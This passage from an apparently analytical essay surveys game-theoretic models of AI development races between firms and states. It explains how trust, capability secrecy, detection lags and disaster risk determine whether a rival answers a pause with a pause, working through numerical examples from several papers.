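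Levin adds obstinate types, which never quit, to a war of attrition in which each side otherwise knows what the prize is worth to the other. Suppose the prize is worth 20 weeks of waiting costs to each side, and the chance of obstinacy is 10 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B. After the start, each side quits with a probability of about 5 per cent a week, and each grows more convinced that the other is obstinate. An ordinary side would quit if it knew its rival never would, so the last moment at which an ordinary A might quit must be the same as for an ordinary B. This requires B to quit at the very start with a probability of one half. If B stays in, A's estimate that B is obstinate rises from 5 to 10 per cent, which matches B's estimate for A. After about 46 weeks, any side still in is certainly obstinate.

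A small difference in reputation therefore settles half of these contests immediately. A difference in stakes can have an even larger effect. If both sides have a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate but the prize is worth twice as much to A, B quits at the start with a probability of about 78 per cent. If the chance of obstinacy is 1 per cent, the probability is 90 per cent. Adding obstinate types thus removes the odd result of the game with complete information, where the side with more to gain quit more often. It also leaves only the symmetric rule, out of the many possible, when values are private and uniform.

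*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) found something similar when the sides can make offers. Once each side has taken its opening position, the outcome doesn't depend on the exact order of offers, as long as both can make them often. The paper also found that delay disappears as the probability of irrationality approaches zero. So between unequal sides, a tiny chance of obstinacy mostly determines who gives way, and a long standoff requires a larger one.

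Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero complain that these "crazy" types abandon the study of rational actors. But a side may have good reasons never to quit. Levin's obstinate type has negative costs, so it gains from continuing whether or not it wins. An AI company that earned more from each new model than it spent on the race would be this type.

### Why the first to stop looks weak

If a public pause is like a concession in one of these games, a competitor has a strong reason not to pause first. In the private-value game, a side with value v can expect v²/2 on average from the contest. Stopping at the start and tossing a coin for the prize would be worth v/2, which is more for every value below 1, so both sides would prefer it. But a side that stops alone gets nothing, and the loser of the toss would want to go back on the deal, so each side holds on in the hope that the other will quit.

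Revealing its value by quitting hurts a player if it meets the same rivals again, as AI companies do with each generation of models, but not in a single contest, which is already over. A company that stopped at time 0.19 has shown that it valued the prize at 0.5, and unless its circumstances change, rivals will expect it to stop early next time. The damage can also spread to other opponents. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), one player faces two opponents in separate disputes, and what either opponent learns about the player carries over to the other, so conceding to one in effect means conceding to both.

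These conclusions depend on an assumption about who bears the harm. In the two-sided games, a side suffers it only while the contest lasts. A side that fears the harm can escape it by conceding, so fearing disaster has the same effect as caring little about the prize. In Sorokin and Winter's model, v is what a side would gain by winning instead of conceding, divided by what it would lose in a disaster. A side that fears disaster twice as much therefore behaves exactly like one that wants the prize half as much. Its rival can't tell the two apart and doesn't need to, because both would concede at the same point. A concession can't reveal a separate commitment to restraint, because the model doesn't include one.

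Levin relaxes the assumption slightly by letting those who quit keep paying until the whole contest is over. Competitors then wait longer to quit, because quitting saves them less. With three competitors and one prize, a competitor with a value of 0.5 waits until time 0.19 to be the first to leave if quitters keep paying in full, and until 0.10 if they keep paying half. If they pay almost nothing, it leaves almost at once. Even in this version, the harm stops once a winner emerges. In a race like the one in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where advancing the technology creates a risk of disaster for every firm, the harm may continue after that.

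## What does private information do in a race that can end in an accident?

A government in a crisis can escape disaster by giving way, but a competitor in a dangerous race can't, because its rivals may still cause an accident. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that a superintelligent AI system outside human control would threaten its developer too, unlike the missiles in an ordinary arms race, which mainly harm the adversary.

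A side in a war of attrition can only hold on or quit, but a racer can also stay in and take more care. A racer can therefore slow down without giving up the prize, and this may be easier for a strong competitor than for a weak one.

### How much safety a racer gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build a powerful AI system first. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety makes no difference, because they never finish.

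A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

If neither of two such teams knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same level of safety and each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. The cut also lowers its payoff by ε in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives e × s/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.

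If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses safety s = c/(1 + e), again capped at 1, so stronger teams take more care. A weak team seldom wins, so its low safety seldom hurts it, while a strong team with low safety would risk spoiling a probable win.

If both capabilities are public, the key quantity is the leader's margin, Δ. When the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level more than Δ lower, for a payoff just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore deter it from overtaking with a safety level of s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

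With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams that know nothing choose full safety and run no risk. The table gives the chance of disaster when they know more.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 85% | 80% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Two strong teams are fairly safe while each thinks it is probably well ahead. If they learn that they are nearly level, each has to cut safety to stay ahead of the other. If they learn that they are far apart, they become safer, because the laggard has nothing to gain by taking risks. On balance, learning their relative positions makes two strong teams less safe.

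The paper's summary says that danger grows with information, but this isn't always true under its formulas. If e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent when teams know no one's capabilities, 78 per cent when they know only their own and 67 per cent when they also know each other's. Extra teams increase the danger if capabilities are public or if nobody knows them, but can reduce it if capabilities are private and μ is high, because the winner of a large field is seldom weak.

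### When luck helps to decide the race

In that model the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. Decisiveness, or m, is their term for how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state whose capability minus safety is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

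Disaster risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a racer gains more by cutting corners when a small lead settles the race. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether secrecy is safer. With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that.

When two states know they are equally capable and m is 20, either can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 88 per cent by cutting safety by 0.1. If m is 2, the same cut raises it only to 55 per cent, so both take much more care. A state that can't see its rival's capability reacts less to a change in m, since it may well be far ahead or far behind.

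Disclosure therefore helps early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, or when it shows a laggard that catching up is impossible. It does harm when it shows two rivals near the finish that they are almost level. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of harmful secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal in the hope that the United States would give up. American planners believed they were far behind, so they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode suggests an unproven claim of strength can spur a rival on. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because it concerns how many missiles each side built, not how carefully they built them.

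In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. If nobody knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both states' safety counts equally, each may choose as little as 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's counted. A state's caution puts only that state at a competitive disadvantage, but a victorious rival may share the benefit. Even a pause by a team that is going to lose makes everyone safer in this extension, whereas in the original model it removes no danger directly.

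### When waiting makes the technology safer

So far each racer has chosen its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states choose in every period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Each can see how much the other knows, so capability is not private. Knowledge has three levels, and a state below the top has a fixed chance of rising one level each period. Such a state can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker one that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the top level, the technology is safe and certain to work. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, with e below 1.

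A laggard's behaviour depends on how much it minds losing (its enmity) and how good its technology is. If enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the laggard usually waits until it has caught up before taking risks, so the danger grows as the gap closes. If enmity is high and the technology gives it a decent chance of winning, the laggard takes risks while it is still behind. The danger then falls when it draws level, because it can get the same performance more safely.

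Safety research can raise the overall risk of disaster in this model. In one numerical example, enmity is only 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and they deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. The overall chance of disaster is then about 4 per cent. If research cuts the risk of the powerful version to 16 per cent, both states deploy it at once and the overall chance rises to about 17 per cent. Sharing partial safety results with a rival can therefore do harm when enmity is low, but is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states may already be deploying their riskiest versions.

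In the 21 per cent case, the leader holds back without any concern for its rival's safety, because it may soon be able to win without risk. A rival would be wrong to read this delay as a willingness to lose. Pressing on is ambiguous too, because, as Stafford and colleagues point out, a leader may deploy a risky version partly to end the race before a more reckless laggard causes a disaster.

### Prisoner's dilemma, coordination or chicken?

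*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the added danger.

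A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. With c below 2, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. With c above 2, it is a coordination problem, in which each country prefers to do the same as the other.

In this model, a second country that accelerates adds no danger, so accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if it did add danger. If each country suffers an extra loss d when both accelerate, the same figures produce four different games, depending on the size of d.

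| c | d | Neither accelerates | One accelerates (its payoff, then the other's) | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 each | 7 and 3 | 5 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0 | 6 each | 5 and 1 | 3 each | Coordination problem |
| 1 | 4 | 6 each | 7 and 3 | 1 each | Chicken |
| 3 | 4 | 6 each | 5 and 1 | −1 each | Holding back is always best |

In a game of chicken, each country wants to accelerate only if the other doesn't. This requires the second racer to add more danger than the first. That could happen if a country racing alone can take precautions, but two countries racing together force each other to drop them.

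A pause means something different in each game. A country with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma would never pause in a single race, so if a country thought to have those payoffs does pause, its rival has misjudged them. In a coordination problem, a pause suggests that the country expects its rival to follow. In chicken, it gives the rival a reason to accelerate, much as a withdrawal does in a crisis. Where pausing is always best, every country pauses, so the rival learns nothing about the country's motives.

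Two states may keep a pause out of self-interest if a disaster is likely enough and harmful enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online post, assumes that nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause, and that a side that builds alone is sure to be first. Building alone is then a bad bet if the chance of disaster exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. The harm from losing doesn't enter the calculation, because a side deciding whether to break a mutual pause has no rival that is building.

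In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a pause is less secure because the rival may still win. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Pausing removes that danger but slows the state down, though it may still win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C, so W measures the winner's advantage and C the harm from losing control. Suppose the two states are equal, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part. Racing is then the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6, and a mutual pause is the only one when C is above about 8.9. In between, each state does best by doing what the other does.

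The middle range is wide because a state that pauses alone reduces the danger only a little. Its rival keeps racing and wins 82 per cent of the time, so the chance of disaster is 12 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced. Pausing becomes easier when luck plays a larger part in the race. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Unequal states may behave differently. In one example, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, C is 2, and W and the uncertainty keep their original values. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it still wins 62 per cent of the time against a racing laggard. The laggard races whatever the leader does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. They also cite open letters, polls and government summits as evidence that the perceived cost of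 losing control is rising. None of this evidence measures C, so it can't show which outcome the United States and China should expect.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that leaves the race is still exposed to a disaster caused by another. If AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −200 to every firm, and a safe win is worth 100 to the winner, then winning is worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average, while letting another firm win is worth −80. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want the race to stop and still keep racing.

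UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports a more hopeful result from the same model. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. The laggard in the subversion example does the opposite, so a credible pause does not always lead a rival to slow down.

### What a racer may be hiding

A competitor may hide how capable it is, how much it values winning, or what it knows about the danger, and a rival should read a pause differently in each case. None of these models makes all three private. Armstrong and colleagues make only capability private, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues, while Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the danger to later work.

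Hidden capability can make a pause a sign of strength. When teams know only their own capabilities, the stronger ones choose more safety, and in the subversion example the favourite pauses. In a war of attrition, by contrast, the side that gives way reveals how little it would bear. But a laggard with poor technology may also wait, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. A competitor that pauses may therefore be well ahead or far behind. It is less likely to be one that knows it is almost level with a rival whose victory it dreads. A rival that correctly concludes the competitor is ahead may still race, because the pause gives the rival a better chance of overtaking.

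How long a competitor will pause depends partly on how much it values winning. Suppose two states are level and C is 1.2. A state with W = 1 will race even if its rival pauses. A state with W = 0.7 will keep pausing as long as its rival does, but will race if its rival races. A rival that recognises this second kind of state can pause with little fear of being exploited.

Firms could also deliberately lower the value of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a pledge to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. If two firms pledged half the prize to causes they valued as much as their own profits, enmity would in effect halve. In a close race with public capabilities, the winner would then choose twice as much safety. Bova and colleagues do not analyse pledges made when capabilities are private, because a pledge would then also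 be a signal, which makes it harder to study.

Evidence about the danger is different because it can change the rival's view of its own prospects. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state's choice depends on how much worse a disaster is than a safe win, divided by how much worse a safe loss is than a safe win. A state that has found evidence of danger can therefore behave like one that cares little about winning. A rival may learn from the first state that its own work is more dangerous than it thought, but it learns only about its competitor from the second. In the RAND example, a rival that raised its estimate of c from 1 to 3 would move from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination problem. It would then prefer to pause if it expected its competitor to stay paused, even if it thought the competitor entirely selfish. But the evidence may concern a flaw that only the competitor's system has.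 Unless the competitor discloses the evidence, the rival also has to guess whether there was any.

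## When will a rival answer a pause with a pause?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms with such preferences find it hard to stop. In their model, a firm eventually learns that its rival has stopped, and can then respond. In most other models of dangerous races, each competitor chooses its pace only once.

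Two identical firms improve their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. A firm's profits grow as its own technology improves and shrink as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops alone keeps earning from what it has built, but its rival may still cause a disaster.

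### If each firm can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* proves that the technology never passes a certain ceiling if each firm sees at once when the other stops and knows that the other maximises its expected profits. To find the ceiling, consider a firm that is level with a rival that has stopped. Continuing raises the firm's profits by some percentage per unit of time but also exposes it to the hazard, so it should stop once the hazard is at least as large as that percentage.

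The proof works backwards from the last firm in the race. If one firm has already stopped when the technology reaches the ceiling, the survivor has nothing more to gain and stops too. If both are still racing at the ceiling, each knows that the other would see it stop and, as the sole survivor, stop immediately. Either firm can therefore end the danger by stopping. Continuing is worse than stopping even in the best case, where the rival stands still, so both stop. The same reasoning covers any number of firms, because each one that stops leaves a smaller group that will also stop.

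The ceiling is not necessarily safe. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. Let the hazard start at 0.1 and grow at a rate of 0.4. It reaches the ceiling of 0.5 after about four units of time, and both firms stop there in every equilibrium, having run a 63 per cent risk of disaster. If they could bind themselves to a common stopping point, they would stop at a hazard of 0.25, because progress by both raises each firm's profits at a rate of only 0.25. That would reduce the risk to 31 per cent. Without a binding agreement, neither will stop that early, because the other would carry on alone to the ceiling. Perfect observation therefore guarantees that a rival will answer a pause with a pause, but only once the hazard has reached the ceiling.

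With other profit functions, the two firms may stop one after the other, both before the ceiling. The second never stops earlier than a monopolist would.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

The detection lag is the time between one firm stopping and its rival learning of it. In *Racing to Ruin* the lag is random. News arrives at a rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it doesn't include when the rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

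The paper's main numerical example covers the race after the ceiling, with a constant hazard of λ = 1 and a discount rate of r = 0.1. A firm's own progress still raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at β = 0.25. Since the hazard exceeds 0.5, a firm that knows its rival has stopped will stop too.

We can compare the firm's options by setting its current profit at 1 per unit of time. If that profit grows at rate g and the firm discounts it at rate k, it is worth 1/(k − g). While either firm is still developing, k is 1.1, which is the ordinary discount rate of 0.1 plus the disaster rate of 1, since a disaster would end the profits. Once both firms have stopped, k is 0.1.

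| What happens | Value to the firm | Value if ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race until disaster | 1/(1.1 − 0.5 + 0.25) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 1/(1.1 + 0.25) | 0.74 |
| Both stop now | 1/0.1 | 10 |
| The firm stops and its rival stops on hearing of it | (1 + 10ω)/(1.35 + ω) | 3.24 |
| The rival stops and the firm stops on hearing of it | (1 + 10ω)/(0.6 + ω) | 5.45 |

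The last two formulas include the term 10ω because news arrives at rate ω and makes the firm's profits safe, which is worth ten times their current level. While the firm waits, those profits shrink in the fourth row and grow in the fifth.

Stopping alone is worthwhile if the value in the fourth row exceeds that in the first. The two are equal when:

(1 + 10ω)/(1.35 + ω) = 1/0.85

Multiplying out gives 0.85 + 8.5ω = 1.35 + ω, so ω = 0.5/7.5 = 1/15. In general, the threshold is rα/(λ − α + β).

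If news is slower than this threshold, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, because neither gains by stopping alone. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so slow news doesn't make disaster inevitable. If news is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

The threshold rate is only 1/15. At that rate, the news takes fifteen units of time on average and the disaster takes one, so the chance that the news comes first is 1 in 16. A firm will accept those odds because safety is worth so much more than racing. The threshold falls to 1/35 if the hazard increases to 2. It rises to 1/5 if the discount rate increases to 0.3, because an impatient firm puts less value on a long safe future.

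### The advantage of stopping second

Even when stopping alone is worthwhile, each firm would rather its rival stopped first. At a news rate of 0.5, stopping second is worth 5.45 and stopping first only 3.24. Until news of the stop reaches the rival, the firm that stopped first loses ground. Past the ceiling, the race therefore becomes a war of attrition.

Faster news shortens this wait. At a rate of 100, stopping second is worth 9.95 and stopping first 9.88, so a firm gains little by holding out, while the danger from both racing is unchanged. *Racing to Ruin* proves that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the average lag. In the example, this guarantee applies only to news rates above about 18. At a rate of 100, it limits the average overshoot to 0.18 units of time, which still allows a 16 per cent chance of disaster. For rates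 between 1/15 and 18, the paper shows that the firms will stop but puts no limit on how long they take. If the disaster comes after one unit of time on average, they may well stop too late.

### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would respond to the news. Suppose instead that the rival may be obstinate (the paper calls this type "crazy"), meaning that it never stops, whatever it hears. Trust is the probability a competitor assigns to its rival being the type that would answer a pause with a pause. Here, trust is the probability p that the rival is rational, and the thresholds are easiest to calculate in odds, p/(1 − p).

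A firm that stops without knowing what its rival is doing is betting that the rival is rational. At a news rate of 0.5, stopping gains the firm 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.07 compared with racing if the rival is rational, and loses it 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 if the rival is crazy. Stopping first is therefore better than racing in expectation if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/2.07, or 0.21, which corresponds to a trust (the probability that the rival is rational) of about 17 per cent.

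Stopping together requires less trust. Suppose both firms are expected to stop today if they are rational, and one considers racing on until it can confirm that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational and has stopped, the firm gets 5.45 by racing on instead of the 10 it could have had at once, a loss of 4.55. If the rival is crazy, the firm avoids the 0.44 it would have lost by stopping alone. It will therefore stop on time if the odds that its rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, or 0.096, which is a probability of about 9 per cent.

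These two figures divide trust into three zones:

- Below 9 per cent, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping together and racing until disaster are both equilibria. A firm does best to stop if it expects its rival to stop today, and to race if it expects its rival to race.
- Above 17 per cent, racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would rather stop first. Stopping together still is one.

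Above 17 per cent trust, two rational firms may still fail to stop. The paper shows that the probability of this is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. If a rational rival were very likely to hold out forever, a firm would have little hope of going second. But it would still think its rival quite likely to be rational and waiting for news, so it would stop first. Therefore, in any equilibrium, either one firm is sure to stop or neither is very likely to hold out forever. At 20 per cent trust, the odds are 0.25 and the limit is (0.21/0.25)², or 71 per cent. At 50 per cent trust, the limit is about 4 per cent.

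The firm in this example is willing to pause at a trust of only 17 per cent, which means it thinks there is an 83 per cent chance that its rival will race until disaster. It can't save itself from such a rival by racing, so it loses little by stopping. If each firm has a 17 per cent chance of being rational, both are rational in only 3 per cent of races, and the other 97 per cent end in disaster whatever a rational firm does. The paper's high-trust zone therefore includes some races that will almost certainly end in disaster.

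The thresholds would be higher for a less dangerous technology, because racing would be less ruinous and a firm would risk more by stopping alone. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would need 38 per cent trust to stop first and 45 per cent to stop at the same time as its rival.

### Why faster news can destroy a pause

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival will respond sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for confirmation, so one that was going to stop together with its rival is more tempted to wait. The table shows the same calculations for other news rates. Its last column is for a firm whose trust is 8.3 per cent, or odds of 0.09.

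| News rate | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Equilibria at a trust of 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.9% | 30% | Stopping together or racing until disaster |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 17% | Only racing until disaster |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | Only racing until disaster |
| 2 | 18% | 7.9% | One stops first and the other follows |

At a news rate of 0.25, the two firms can stop together, though they may not. Above about 0.43, they can no longer do so, because each would rather wait to see whether the other has really stopped. Neither trusts the other enough to stop first, so they race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the rate passes about 1.79. Raising the rate from 0.25 to 1 would therefore remove the only safe outcome, even though each firm would be better informed.

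At this level of trust, the limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is 90 per cent when news arrives at a rate of 2, and still 30 per cent when news is almost instant. If trust is below about 4.7 per cent, no speed of news makes it worthwhile to stop first.

When news arrives at a rate below 0.25, slowing it further does not make it easier to stop together, and the required trust stays at 6.9 per cent. In that range, the most tempting way to cheat is to delay briefly rather than wait indefinitely for confirmation.

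These results matter for proposals to make AI development more transparent. If two companies doubt each other and plan to pause on the same day, a better view of each other's laboratories could give each a reason to wait for the other, but if one is prepared to pause first, a better view can only help. Methods for detecting a pause are a separate problem, but their value depends on which plan the companies have.

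### What a stop proves in this model

Crazy types never stop, so a stop proves that a firm is rational. Its rival will then stop too, because it wants the danger to end and can end it by stopping. The rival would do this whether the firm was weak or committed, so unlike a government in a crisis, it doesn't need to know which.

A firm also learns from silence if it expected its rival to stop. Suppose its trust was 50 per cent, it expected a rational rival to stop today, and the news rate is 0.5. The chance that news of a stop has not arrived after two units of time is about 37 per cent, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.37 and trust falls to 27 per cent. After four units, trust is 12 per cent. If the firm never expected its rival to stop first, it learns nothing from the same silence.

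Stopping reveals so much about a firm only because of how the model defines the types. A rational firm stops because it expects to earn more that way, so it needs no commitment to restraint. No firm in the model can stop to lure its rival into stopping and then start again, because stopping is irreversible. The paper justifies this assumption by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. The assumption may fit a company that closes a research programme, but it doesn't fit one that moves a training run from November to January.

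The danger also has to end when development does. The first version of *Racing to Ruin* considers a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped improving it. A firm that stops then avoids adding to the hazard but still faces the hazard that already exists. It stops when its percentage gain in profits is no larger than the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of r and the current hazard. Suppose that gain is 0.5, r is 0.1 and the hazard grows by 0.15 per unit of time. If the current hazard is 0.1, the test gives 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and the firm stops. If it is 0.4, the test gives 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, and the firm keeps going. A firm that already faces a large risk has less expected future profit to protect. So a rival that learns the technology is more dangerous than it thought might become less willing to answer a pause with its own.

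In another variant, every firm still in the race adds to the danger. The first version suggests that in this case, when one firm stops, the race becomes safer for its rival, which may encourage it to race for longer.

### When firms can start again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms resume after a pause. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is a hazard only while at least one firm's capability is above the threshold, and it may grow with the distance. A firm that pauses above the threshold therefore stays in danger until the threshold catches up.

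The paper compares two simple patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, two firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race on because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait at once, later or never.

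A rival that keeps racing after the leader slows down may therefore be following the pacing profile. An observer would be wrong to take its speed as a refusal to cooperate, because the rival may slow down once it has caught up.

With α and β defined as before, two cutoffs divide the paper's "effective hazard" into three regions. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value it actually has.

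Two firms that pace forever avoid the hazard but give up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) compared with racing. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing. Racing is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two level firms pacing along the threshold forever. The second cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if it expects its rival to race forever, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

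In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, so both patterns are possible. The leader is at the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader races, its payoff is 0.3448 per unit of current profit. If it paces until its rival catches up, it gets 0.3396 if both then race and about 0.370 if both then pace. The leader makes the same initial sacrifice in the last two cases, but it does better than by racing from the start only if both firms pace after the rival catches up.

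Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favour pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.3 and g at 0.5, the firms in the example would only race. If g rose to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing everywhere would no longer be an equilibrium. When safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities, a firm gives up very little by pacing.

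However, pacing requires the frontier to be close to the safety threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and g back at 0.5, two level firms will pause if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. At that distance, the wait lasts an eighth of a unit of time and carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster. If the firms are further above the threshold, they race on, even though the hazard is the same. A rival may therefore not answer a pause late in the race that it would have answered earlier.

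These results concern firms that look only at their current positions. Firms that also remember the past can threaten to race forever if either breaks away. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat, the most severe they can make, sustains permanent pacing if and only if both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level at the threshold race in every equilibrium.

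### When internal progress is hidden

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed deployment lag, L, which represents the time between building a model and releasing it. Two firms tacitly agree to advance along the safety threshold, and each will race forever if it sees that the other has started racing. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

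The longest lag that still sustains pacing depends on the danger. With the same α, β, r and g, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, secret racing is worth:

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4L)

This reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61. With a longer lag, each firm would do better to break away. If the hazard is only 0.6, the longest lag at which pacing can last falls to about 0.09. If the hazard is 1 or more, pacing can last at any lag, because neither firm wants to race, whatever its rival does. Transparency about internal models is therefore most valuable when the danger is large enough to make pacing better than racing but too small to deter racing on its own. Racing remains a possible outcome at every lag.

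In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. Two firms that are already pacing need news only of a breakaway, and the sooner it arrives, the less there is to gain by cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, faster news can destroy a joint stop, because a firm that doubts whether its rival will stop can use the news to delay its own stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research.

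### What neither model includes

Neither model includes a public announcement of a pause. A firm stops or slows down, and its rival learns of this when the news happens to arrive. The omission matters most when racing and stopping are both equilibria, because a firm's best choice then depends on what it expects its rival to do. A company that named a date for its pause might shift those expectations even if it revealed nothing about its type. Neither paper shows how much such an announcement would achieve.

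Both papers also assume two firms that have the same payoffs and both know the hazard. Neither firm can have private evidence of danger, and a leader can't pause because it is privately confident of winning anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include the number of firms and their resources, which both papers leave out. They find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical level. Their model also lets a firm commit to caution.

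Neither model includes commitment to restraint as a hidden trait. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered losses to society. Their model has no uncertainty about types, so a slowdown can't change what a rival believes about the firm's motives.

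## When does a pause separate the committed from the uncommitted?

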